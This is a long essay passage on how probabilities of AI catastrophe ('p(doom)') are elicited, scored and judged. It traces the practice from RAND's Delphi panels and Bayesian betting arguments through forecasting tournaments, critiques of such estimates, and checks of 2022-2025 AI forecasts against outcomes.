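Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in 2008. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel (2011) surveyed people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Vincent Müller and Bostrom (2014) sent a questionnaire to four groups, including the hundred most cited authors in AI.

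| Survey | Who answered | Human-level AI | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 67 computer scientists | Few expected it in under 20 years | About half thought the takeover risk negligible; most of the rest thought it substantial |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Participants at the 2008 conference | Not the main subject | Median 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100 |
| Baum and colleagues | 21 conference participants | Most expected it within decades | Estimates varied widely |
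| Müller and Bostrom | 170 of the 549 people they invited | Median 50% date of 2040 | Mean of 18% for an existential catastrophe, if human-level AI arrives |

The figures in the last column come from different questions. Sandberg and Bostrom asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction before a deadline, so the answers had to allow for the chance that nobody would build an AI capable of it in time. Müller and Bostrom told people to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point and asked about its long-run effect. The second figure should therefore be higher even if both groups held the same beliefs.

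Who answered matters at least as much. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people from conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, while the highly cited authors put it at 8%. Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed people who had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. They left out blank answers and warned that some might have meant zero, in which case the true median was lower.

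None of these four surveys was a Delphi study, because respondents never saw the group's answers and had no second round. The survey by Baum and colleagues has the closest link to RAND, through the journal that published it, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Khodyakov and colleagues credit that journal and one other with popularising Delphi from the late 1960s. Its founding editor, Harold Linstone, edited *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications* (1975) with Murray Turoff, and Helmer and Dalkey wrote chapters for it. Müller and Bostrom compared their results with earlier AI surveys, including Michie's.

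Opinion polling accounts for much of the remaining resemblance. In *The Power of Secret Knowledge*, Griessl (2023) repeats Dayé's point that RAND's methods drew on the sampling and election forecasting of the 1930s and 1940s. Griessl adds that pollsters use people's answers as data for their own predictions, whereas RAND asked the respondents to predict. The AI surveys also ask respondents to predict. Michie may simply have thought it natural to ask computer scientists about computers.

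### The other ancestry of p(doom)

The habit of stating a personal probability of AI disaster owes little to these questionnaires. It has an older source in Bayesian statistics, whose followers revise their subjective probabilities as evidence comes in. I. J. Good, a Bayesian statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965, about a year after RAND's 1964 study, that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not to exist before 2000. Like most p(doom) figures today, his forecast was one person's judgement.

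Prediction markets are another source. From about 1990 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should bet on disputed scientific questions, so that the market price would serve as a public probability. In 2006 Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of posts on reasoning and the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky's favourite authority on probability was the physicist E. T. Jaynes. The posts became the foundation of LessWrong, a discussion site launched in 2009. Its members, who call themselves rationalists, made a habit of giving numerical probabilities for their beliefs, placing small bets and checking their own calibration.

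"P(doom)" began as slang in this community. It spread to journalists and company executives after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made AI risk a popular subject. Most people who use the term have probably never heard of Delphi.

The two lines of influence met at IARPA. Hanson was on the George Mason University team, which ran a prediction market in the agency's forecasting tournament. Matheny joined the agency in 2009, two years after writing a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute later asked superforecasters about AI, it based its questions on the rationalists' worries and its scoring on Tetlock's research.

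### Had RAND never existed

Personal p(doom) figures would almost certainly look the same without RAND. Savage and the earlier Bayesians had worked out the theory of subjective probability independently, and Good was already applying it to machines. Surveys of AI researchers would also look much the same, since a scientist needs only a questionnaire to find out what colleagues think.

Without RAND, forecasting tournaments would probably look the same, because weather forecasters had a formula for scoring probabilities in 1950 and Tetlock's experiments grew out of political psychology. This is somewhat uncertain, because RAND helped make it respectable for governments to pay for forecasts of unprecedented events, and IARPA might otherwise have had a harder time justifying the money. Step-by-step risk models would still exist, because engineers at Bell Laboratories drew the first fault trees,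 which trace how small failures combine into a large one, for the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s.

Delphi panels on AI are the clear exception, because their combination of rounds, medians and quartile ranges comes from RAND, as does the name, though someone else might have invented something similar. Scenarios are harder to judge. Generals had imagined future wars for centuries before Herman Kahn, but his scenarios gave business planners a style to copy, and some writers on AI now use a similar one.

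## Stating a belief as a probability

Anyone who gives a p(doom) figure accepts that a person can put a probability on something that will happen once or never, an idea L. J. Savage had to talk David Blackwell into. Such a probability is usually defined through a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a major war breaks out by 2040. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell it at 20 cents, your probability of war by then is 20%.

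Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian who worked as an actuary, developed this idea independently in the 1920s. They also used betting to argue that beliefs should follow the rules of probability. Suppose someone will pay 30 cents for the war ticket and 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is no war. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.10 and pay back exactly $1 whatever happens. Prices that can't be exploited this way are called coherent, and they behave like probabilities, so the chances of war and no war add up to 100%. In 1954 Savage derived the same rules from assumptions about how a rational person chooses between options. According to Math Alliance's *Bayesian Statistics 1* (2013), a set of lecture slides, most other routes to this result also start from gambling or from some idea of what "rational" means.

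Coherence only requires one person's beliefs to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives war a 0.1% chance and no war 99.9% is coherent, and so is someone who says 90% and 10%. Evidence should bring their estimates closer. Bayes' theorem specifies how to revise a starting probability, called a prior, as evidence arrives. *What Are the Odds* (2018), an article on the chance of nuclear war, calls a prior objective if it follows from known facts, as when someone picks one of five urns at random. Without such facts the prior is subjective, and reasonable people will probably start from different ones. Their estimates will stay far apart if little evidence comes in.

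Another problem with betting on extinction is that nobody would be left to collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got round this by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Doubling the money over 13 years works out at about 5.5% interest a year, so a person with no fear of AI might accept the bet as a somewhat expensive loan. Accepting it therefore doesn't show that someone thinks the chance of doom is at least 50%, although the two-to-one repayment might suggest that.

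### The nuclear accident that had not happened

By the late 1950s no American nuclear weapon had gone off by accident. R. A. Fisher, the most influential statistician of the time, thought he had no way of judging the probability until one did. RAND took a different view in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), a memorandum that the sociologist Fred Iklé wrote with the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and a young statistician, Albert Madansky.

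Goldman tells the story of the statistical part in *Bayes' Gift*, an article for actuaries based on Sharon McGrayne's history of Bayes' theorem. Savage, on a visit to RAND, challenged Iklé and Madansky to calculate the chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion. Madansky had paid for his graduate studies by working for Arthur Bailey, an insurance actuary who disliked Fisher's methods because they assigned zero probability to anything that had not yet happened. Madansky found a list of major accidents involving unarmed nuclear weapons. He reasoned that any nonzero chance of a detonation on each occasion adds up to a significant chance over enough occasions. In Goldman's illustration, a one-in-a-million chance on each of 10,000 occasions over five years gives about a 1% chance of at least one detonation.

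A clean record is evidence of safety, but often weak evidence. Suppose an analyst in 1958 thinks the yearly chance of an accidental detonation is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20, and initially considers the two equally likely. Thirteen years without a detonation have a 98.7% chance of occurring if the risk is low and a 51% chance if it is high. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the risk is high falls from 50% to 51 / (51 + 98.7), or about 34%, which implies a 14% chance of a detonation in the next ten years. If the analyst had initially given the high risk only a 1% probability, the ten-year chance would be just over 1%. Both calculations use the same record correctly, and the twelvefold difference between their results comes entirely from the priors.

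The record also covers years when fewer weapons were in circulation. If the number of flights with bombs aboard is about to multiply, thirteen years without an accidental detonation are evidence about fewer than thirteen future years.

Insurers had faced the same problem. In the mid-1950s the chief executive of an American insurance company asked his chief actuary, Laurence Longley-Cook, how likely two passenger planes were to collide in mid-air. Goldman recounts that Longley-Cook looked at data on airline accidents in general and expected "anything from 0 to 4" collisions in ten years. The range was wide, but it was enough for him to recommend reinsurance. One collision happened two years later and another four years after that.

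Iklé's recommendations also did not depend on the exact figure. The memorandum proposed locks on the weapons and sensors to keep a warhead from firing without authorisation. Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces a later account in which Iklé recalled also recommending that two people always be in charge of critical controls. He said that General Curtis LeMay ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation. Locks cost little compared with the loss of a city, so they made sense whether the risk was 1% or 14%, but LeMay would have needed a much better estimate to justify grounding the bombers.

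*One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver) and *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) both report that no nuclear weapon has yet detonated by accident, despite numerous accidents and close calls. This could mean that the risk was always low, that the precautions worked, or that the world was lucky. Later analysts had more evidence. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), assessments of unauthorised use relied first on expert judgement and later on engineering analysis of the safeguards. Madansky's argument also needed occasions that could be counted and a list of near misses. His point that something can still happen even if it never has also applies to estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, but there is no agreed list of occasions on which to base the calculation.

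### Grading a forecast

Forecasters who cannot justify a number from theory can still earn trust through their record. Two scoring rules are in common use. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist who published it in 1950, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, and the best possible score is zero. A 20% forecast earns these scores:

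| Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |
| The event does not happen | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules both give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes 20% and reports it expects a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 10% or 30% instead would raise the expected score to 0.17, which is worse. The rules differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, but an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule.

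Neither rule helps much with very small probabilities. Suppose Ann and Ben answer the same 100 questions about unrelated, unlikely events. Ann always says 0.1%, Ben always says 1%, and Ben is right. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case Ann scores better under both rules. They would need to answer about 650 such questions for the logarithmic score to have a 95% chance of picking the right forecaster, whether that is Ann or Ben. Few people have answered that many questions about events so unlikely.

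In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University imagine two forecasters. One gives the true probability of every event. The other does the same, except that it says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred. They calculate that the first forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million questions to be 95% sure of scoring better under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier rule.

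Those figures are so large because the two forecasters in the thought experiment answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, the same kind of calculation gives roughly 100,000 questions under either rule, of which about a thousand would be long shots. That is still far more than any tournament could ask, so the conclusion still holds.

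Extinction forecasts are a worse case, because they can be scored only if humanity survives. If it survives to 2100, whoever gave the lowest probability of extinction gets the best score, even if survival was lucky. A forecaster who cares only about their score therefore does best to give a probability of zero, whatever they believe.

This undercuts one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for thinking that estimates are too high. They point out that the logarithmic rule penalizes underestimates of rare events far more than overestimates, so an unsure forecaster will report a number from the top of their range to be safe. But a forecaster who underestimates the risk of extinction will never receive that penalty. Even for smaller disasters, the rule rewards reporting the average of the range, as they acknowledge in a note. Someone torn equally between 0.01% and 1% should say about 0.5%, which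 is also the right figure for weighing costs and benefits.

### Predicting one another

In 2021, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, an attempt to pay people for good answers to questions that nobody can resolve. Each forecaster predicts what other careful forecasters will say, and earns more the closer they get. In one arrangement, two teams work separately and each guesses the other's median forecast. Because neither team can see the other's work, the best strategy should be to study the question properly and assume that the other team has done the same.

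Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method has worked in some settings. In tests, including some on the effects of Covid-19 policies, its forecasts were as good as those from traditional scoring. They note that its defence assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that forecasters have no better way of guessing what the others will say. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI extinction. Forecasters have little evidence to uncover through extra effort, and the Forecasting Research Institute has already published the medians from a 2022 tournament on existential risks that used this scoring. Forecasters in a later tournament could start from those medians and adjust slightly, and their estimates would converge even if no one had learned anything new.

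The Covid-19 results are decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people work as hard as ordinary scoring does. They are much weaker evidence of how well it works on questions where everyone may share the same mistake, because a forecaster who sees the mistake and expects the others to make it will score better by copying it.

### An hour with an interviewer, or a remark on a podcast

Decision analysts tried to improve the number as the expert produced it. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein's 1975 interview procedure, from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), has five stages. In the first, the interviewer explains the purpose and looks for motives that could distort the answer. A manager may want a project approved, for example, or may treat a forecast as a promise. In the second, they define the quantity so exactly that a clairvoyant could state its value without asking what it means.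 In the third, the interviewer draws out what the expert is relying on and warns about common errors.

The interviewer asks for numbers only after these steps, starting with the extremes rather than the expert's best guess, because people who start from a central figure tend to stay too close to it, an error known as anchoring. The interviewer also gets the expert to imagine how the outcome could fall beyond those extremes. This is meant to prevent overly narrow ranges, like the quartile ranges given by Raiffa's engineers, which held the true value a third of the time instead of half. To find a probability, the interviewer may use a wheel with two coloured sectors and ask whether the expert would rather bet on the event or on a spin landing on orange. They adjust the orange sector until the expert has no preference between the bets. In the last stage, they plot the answers and ask whether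 the expert really believes the result.

The procedure also aims to counter unstated assumptions and availability bias, the habit of judging an event likely because an example comes easily to mind. Availability bias probably affected RAND's 1964 war panel, and unstated assumptions probably affected its weapons panel.

An interviewer can't supply knowledge the expert lacks, and the probability wheel is useless for very small probabilities because a 0.1% sector is about a third of a degree wide. But a client who gets a number this way at least knows what event it refers to and what the expert had in mind.

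Most well-known p(doom) figures come from a sentence in an interview or a post:

| Person | Occasion | Figure | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | LessWrong post, April 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete |
| Christiano | Same post | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Same |
| Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission | Podcast, November 2023 | 15% | "Doom" | None |
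| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | BBC radio, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Thirty years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Axios event, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

Christiano defines his events carefully, and his figure more than doubles when the event changes. Khan's 15% and Amodei's 25% can't be compared with either of Christiano's figures, because nobody knows what they would have said about his events. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book on AI and extinction, comes with a warning about comparing such figures directly. It groups people by their reasons instead of their numbers, and marks those who lead or co-founded companies that build the systems in question. An SRI interviewer would have asked at the start about motives that come with such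 a role.

Khan presented her 15% estimate as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would be comfortable calling optimistic. So two people can agree on a probability and still disagree about whether it is alarming.

### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to how governments use these figures, but not in principle to giving a unique event a probability. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways, and that each fails for AI extinction.

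Induction estimates a probability from past cases. An insurer estimates your chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no earlier event resembles extinction by AI. The extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deduction estimates a probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids larger than any that have hit us in recorded history by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as feelings "dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For the reasons already given, track records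 can't settle which group is right.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would reveal an election forecaster's bias towards incumbents, but nothing comparable would reveal this bias. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so governments should not restrict AI development because of these estimates. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

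A commenter on the essay found the weak point in this last step. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as Narayanan and Kapoor also claim, likely to increase the risk. Policies should hold up whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the essay that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. That principle is respectable but political, and it would lead to the same conclusion whether or not the forecasts were any good.

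Officials who decline to state a probability still imply one through their decisions. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $10 trillion and turns down a $10 billion programme that would cut the risk by a tenth. On those figures, it is acting as if the risk is below 1%, which may be right.

Rough numbers may also be good enough. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, has long argued for estimating the yearly risk of nuclear war to the nearest power of ten. In a chapter in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he reasons that nuclear war would be so catastrophic that only a very small yearly probability could be acceptable. If the most a country would tolerate were one in a million, an estimate of 1% could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and the risk would still be unacceptable.

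The reply works less well for AI. Someone estimating the risk of nuclear war can start from past crises, while estimates of AI risk differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' upper quartile was 12%, more than a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile. And if the standard of acceptable risk is strict enough, almost anything that someone can imagine ending the world would fail it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

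Another reader of their essay raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't fix. A government needs to know how much a particular measure would lower the risk. For an asteroid, one can estimate the danger if nobody acts and compare it with the danger if someone launches a rocket to deflect it. AI has no such baseline. Companies already work to make their systems controllable, because customers won't buy products that ignore instructions. When someone gives a p(doom) of 10%, it is unclear how much of that effort they are assuming. Most published figures are therefore close to useless in a cost-benefit calculation, and are more useful as evidence that some informed people are seriously worried.

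### Separating ignorance from chance

A recurring complaint in this dispute is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests using several numbers instead. He starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely a star is on the next roll.

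You can see three of the six sides, and one of them has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief, a term from a branch of mathematics called Dempster-Shafer theory. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance and would disappear if you saw the hidden sides.

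For AI risk, Lohn would ask each expert for a triplet [C, N, I]: how certain they are of catastrophe, how certain they are that there will be none, and how ignorant they are. The three numbers add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N).

The triplets show differences that a p(doom) figure hides. An expert at [0.25, 0.75, 0] and one at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both have a probability of 25%, but the first thinks they know the odds and the second admits to knowing almost nothing. Lohn also shows that two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

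The formula for probability breaks down in simple cases, though. One of Lohn's hypothetical experts has the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], meaning some reason to fear catastrophe, no reason to rule it out, and a great deal of ignorance. The formula gives 0.15 / 0.15, a probability of 100%. This is like seeing one side of the die, finding a star, and concluding that every roll will be a star. An expert who knows nothing, with the triplet [0, 0, 1], gets 0 / 0, which is undefined. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give the first expert 57.5% and the second 50%, but it would also change the answer for the original die from 1/3 to 5/12. The triplet doesn't determine a probability without an assumption about the hidden sides, and most of the disagreement about AI is over that assumption.

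The formula is also very sensitive to small changes when ignorance is high. Changing [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] to [0.001, 0.001, 0.998] raises the probability from 25% to 50%, but no interviewer could reliably distinguish 0.003 from 0.001.

Combining experts' judgments causes further problems. If ten experts each have a triplet of [0.2, 0, 0.8], the standard rules give a joint Belief of 89%. That is reasonable if each has separate evidence, but badly wrong if they have all read the same articles. Lohn warns about this and suggests a different rule for shared evidence. The rules can disagree even when the experts are independent. If two experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe, one rule gives a Plausibility of about 4% and another gives 32%. Lohn calls the variety of strange results "an important shortcoming".

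The most useful part of Lohn's proposal is two extra questions, which need none of this arithmetic. Officials would still ask how likely a catastrophe is, but they would also ask how strong the evidence for it is and how strong the evidence against it is. An expert who answers "10%, but I have little evidence either way" tells a minister more than one who answers only "10%". No one knows whether Belief and Plausibility would be more accurate than probabilities. Lohn thinks they might be less accurate, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, and hopes there will never be enough AI catastrophes to test this.

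## Choosing experts and testing whether expertise predicts

RAND's methods for collecting judgements assume that people who know a subject can forecast it. Nobody can test this assumption on forecasts of extinction by 2100, but researchers have tested it on nearer events, starting at RAND in the 1940s. Enough forecasts about AI have now reached their target dates to test it on AI as well.

### RAND's own tests

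RAND's first study of how well people predict events came before Delphi. For *The Prediction of Social and Technological Events* (1950), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, with A. L. Skogstad and the statistician M. A. Girshick, asked 26 people to assign probabilities to the possible answers to questions about politics and technology that would be settled in the coming months. Participants either worked alone, discussed a question before answering separately, or agreed on one answer as a group. Groups predicted better than people working alone.

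The study's clearest lesson was about working together. It is less informative about knowledge because its questions covered so many fields that every participant was an amateur on most of them. A specialist's advantage on their own subject would hardly show up.

Norman Dalkey tried to find the people who know most by asking them to rate their own competence. In the symposium volume *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, Dalkey (1967) reported no significant correlation between these ratings and people's accuracy on questions with checkable answers. But a subgroup of the more confident people usually did slightly better than the whole group. In Robert Campbell's doctoral thesis on business forecasting, a thorough study, this gain appeared only after Campbell combined two kinds of self-rating.

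Dalkey found a stronger pattern in experiments published in 1969, in which students answered almanac questions. When a group's average self-rating on a question was high, its answer tended to be close to the truth. This is consistent with the poor results for individuals because people use rating scales differently. Suppose a boastful engineer rates herself 5 on bridges and 4 on reactors, and a modest one rates himself 3 and 2. The difference between the two engineers' ratings reflects their temperaments, but their averages, 4 for bridges and 3 for reactors, correctly show that the pair know more about bridges. So a panel's self-ratings are a decent guide to which of its answers to trust, but a poor one for choosing among its members.

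Almanac questions differ from forecasts because they already have answers, which someone in the group may half remember. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, therefore also tested the techniques on real predictions, but only short-range ones. Bernice Brown had considered these the easy case. She wrote in *Delphi Process* (1968) that forecasts for the next week or month are usually accurate enough to be useful, but RAND's customers wanted to know about the next ten to fifty years.

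### Tetlock's experts and the Good Judgment Project

The best-known test of expert forecasting began in the 1980s, when Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Their disagreement made it unclear what "expert" meant.

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. By 2003 he had about 28,000 forecasts, which he analysed in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's deficit growing, shrinking or staying about the same.

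On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gives each outcome one chance in three. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain failed to happen. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so some knowledge helped. But specialists did no better in their own field than well-read experts from other fields, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat almost everyone. Experts who explained the world through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and they did especially badly on long-range forecasts within their own speciality.

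The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in IARPA's forecasting tournament, had better results. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for about 500 questions on world events and revised them as news came in. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. A training session of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10%.

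After the first year, the organisers took the best 58 of 2,800 volunteers, about 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. Some of the 58 had surely just been lucky, but about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title in that tournament, and others qualified later on the public site Good Judgment Open. Few were specialists in what they forecast, so the project found people whose forecasting skill carried over from one topic to the next.

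The superforecasters showed their skill under favourable conditions. Most questions closed within a year, so forecasters soon learned whether they had been right, and the organisers could pick the best from hundreds of scored answers. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead, but the accuracy of Tetlock's earlier experts had fallen towards chance at about five years.

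Some longer forecasts do better. In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move, though both kinds of change are rare. This may be because a country needs years of visible work to build a bomb, whereas a border can move after a sudden collapse. If so, expertise is more likely to help predict an AI catastrophe that follows years of visible developments, and forecasters disagree about whether one would.

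### Who gets onto an AI panel

The people who run AI forecasts choose their experts by publication record, by invitation or by letting them nominate themselves, and each method affects the results differently.

Surveys of AI researchers usually invite everyone who recently published at the field's main conferences. This keeps the organisers' preferences out of the selection, but only about 15% of those invited answered the largest survey, in 2023. A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who answer aren't typical of those invited, but the distortion can then be large in either direction.

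For example, suppose a team invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 600 put the chance of disaster at 1% and 400 put it at 10%. The median is 1%. If a fifth of the worried researchers answer but only a tenth of the others do, the team gets 80 worried replies and 60 unworried ones, and publishes a median of 10%. If the response rates are reversed, the median stays at 1%, but 75% of the replies come from unworried researchers, who make up only 60% of those invited. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer because they think the subject is important, or less likely because they are tired of being asked.

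The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its experts by invitation. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025 and is meant to run for three years, included 339 experts at launch, from AI science, industry, economics and policy research. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words in total to explain their reasoning. The drawback of invitation is that the organisers decide who is eminent. RAND had the same problem in 1964, when just over half of the respondents had ties to RAND.

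Self-nomination attracts people who already care about the topic. In late 2024, 421 people responded when the website AI Digest asked its newsletter readers and followers on X to forecast what AI would do in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction, but that figure can't be taken as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

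Occupation affects even honest forecasts. A researcher at a leading company has seen unreleased models and works with colleagues who expect fast progress. A professor may know the theory just as well but have last used a system that is six months out of date. Neither has special knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous system.

Financial interests can push risk estimates up or down. The head of an AI company gains from telling investors that major advances are close, and may also gain from telling regulators that the danger is small. Warnings of danger can work as advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful. Researchers at safety organisations depend on funders who think the danger is real. Todd (2025) compared five groups' forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive and concluded that every group has different weaknesses. That is a reason to score each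 group's forecasts.

### Forecasts of AI that have come due

The best comparison of specialists and superforecasters on scored forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, but their accuracy differed more on the AI questions.

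| What AI systems achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
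| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than happened, and the superforecasters were further off. The four questions are nearly the same question, because language models improved faster than expected across many kinds of tasks, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four. Treating the questions as independent would therefore overstate the evidence that the experts understood AI better. On that assumption, the experts' forecasts gave the actual outcomes about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' forecasts did, which would be very strong evidence.

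The climate questions are another reason not to give the AI experts too much credit. Forecasters estimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may simply be because people who work on a technology are optimistic about it.

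Individual forecasters of either kind also didn't beat two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend line. Tetlock had found much the same about trends twenty years before. Members of the public did far worse. Their typical score would have ranked near the bottom 3% of the tournament, so some kind of knowledge or effort does help.

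The self-nominated forecasters in AI Digest's survey did rather well on benchmarks for 2025, and badly on money.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real software bugs fixed (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking-contest tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
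| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The mathematics forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had reached 24% before most of the year began. The forecasters expected AI to transform the world within a decade or so, yet they guessed only half of what the companies would be earning a year later. Epoch AI found that many had assumed revenue would keep growing two to three times a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", and it did.

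Specialists in biology made a similar mistake by misjudging what AI could already do. In a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters, most of the experts thought AI would not cross one important threshold until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2025 that AI had already crossed it early that year.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly, since what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

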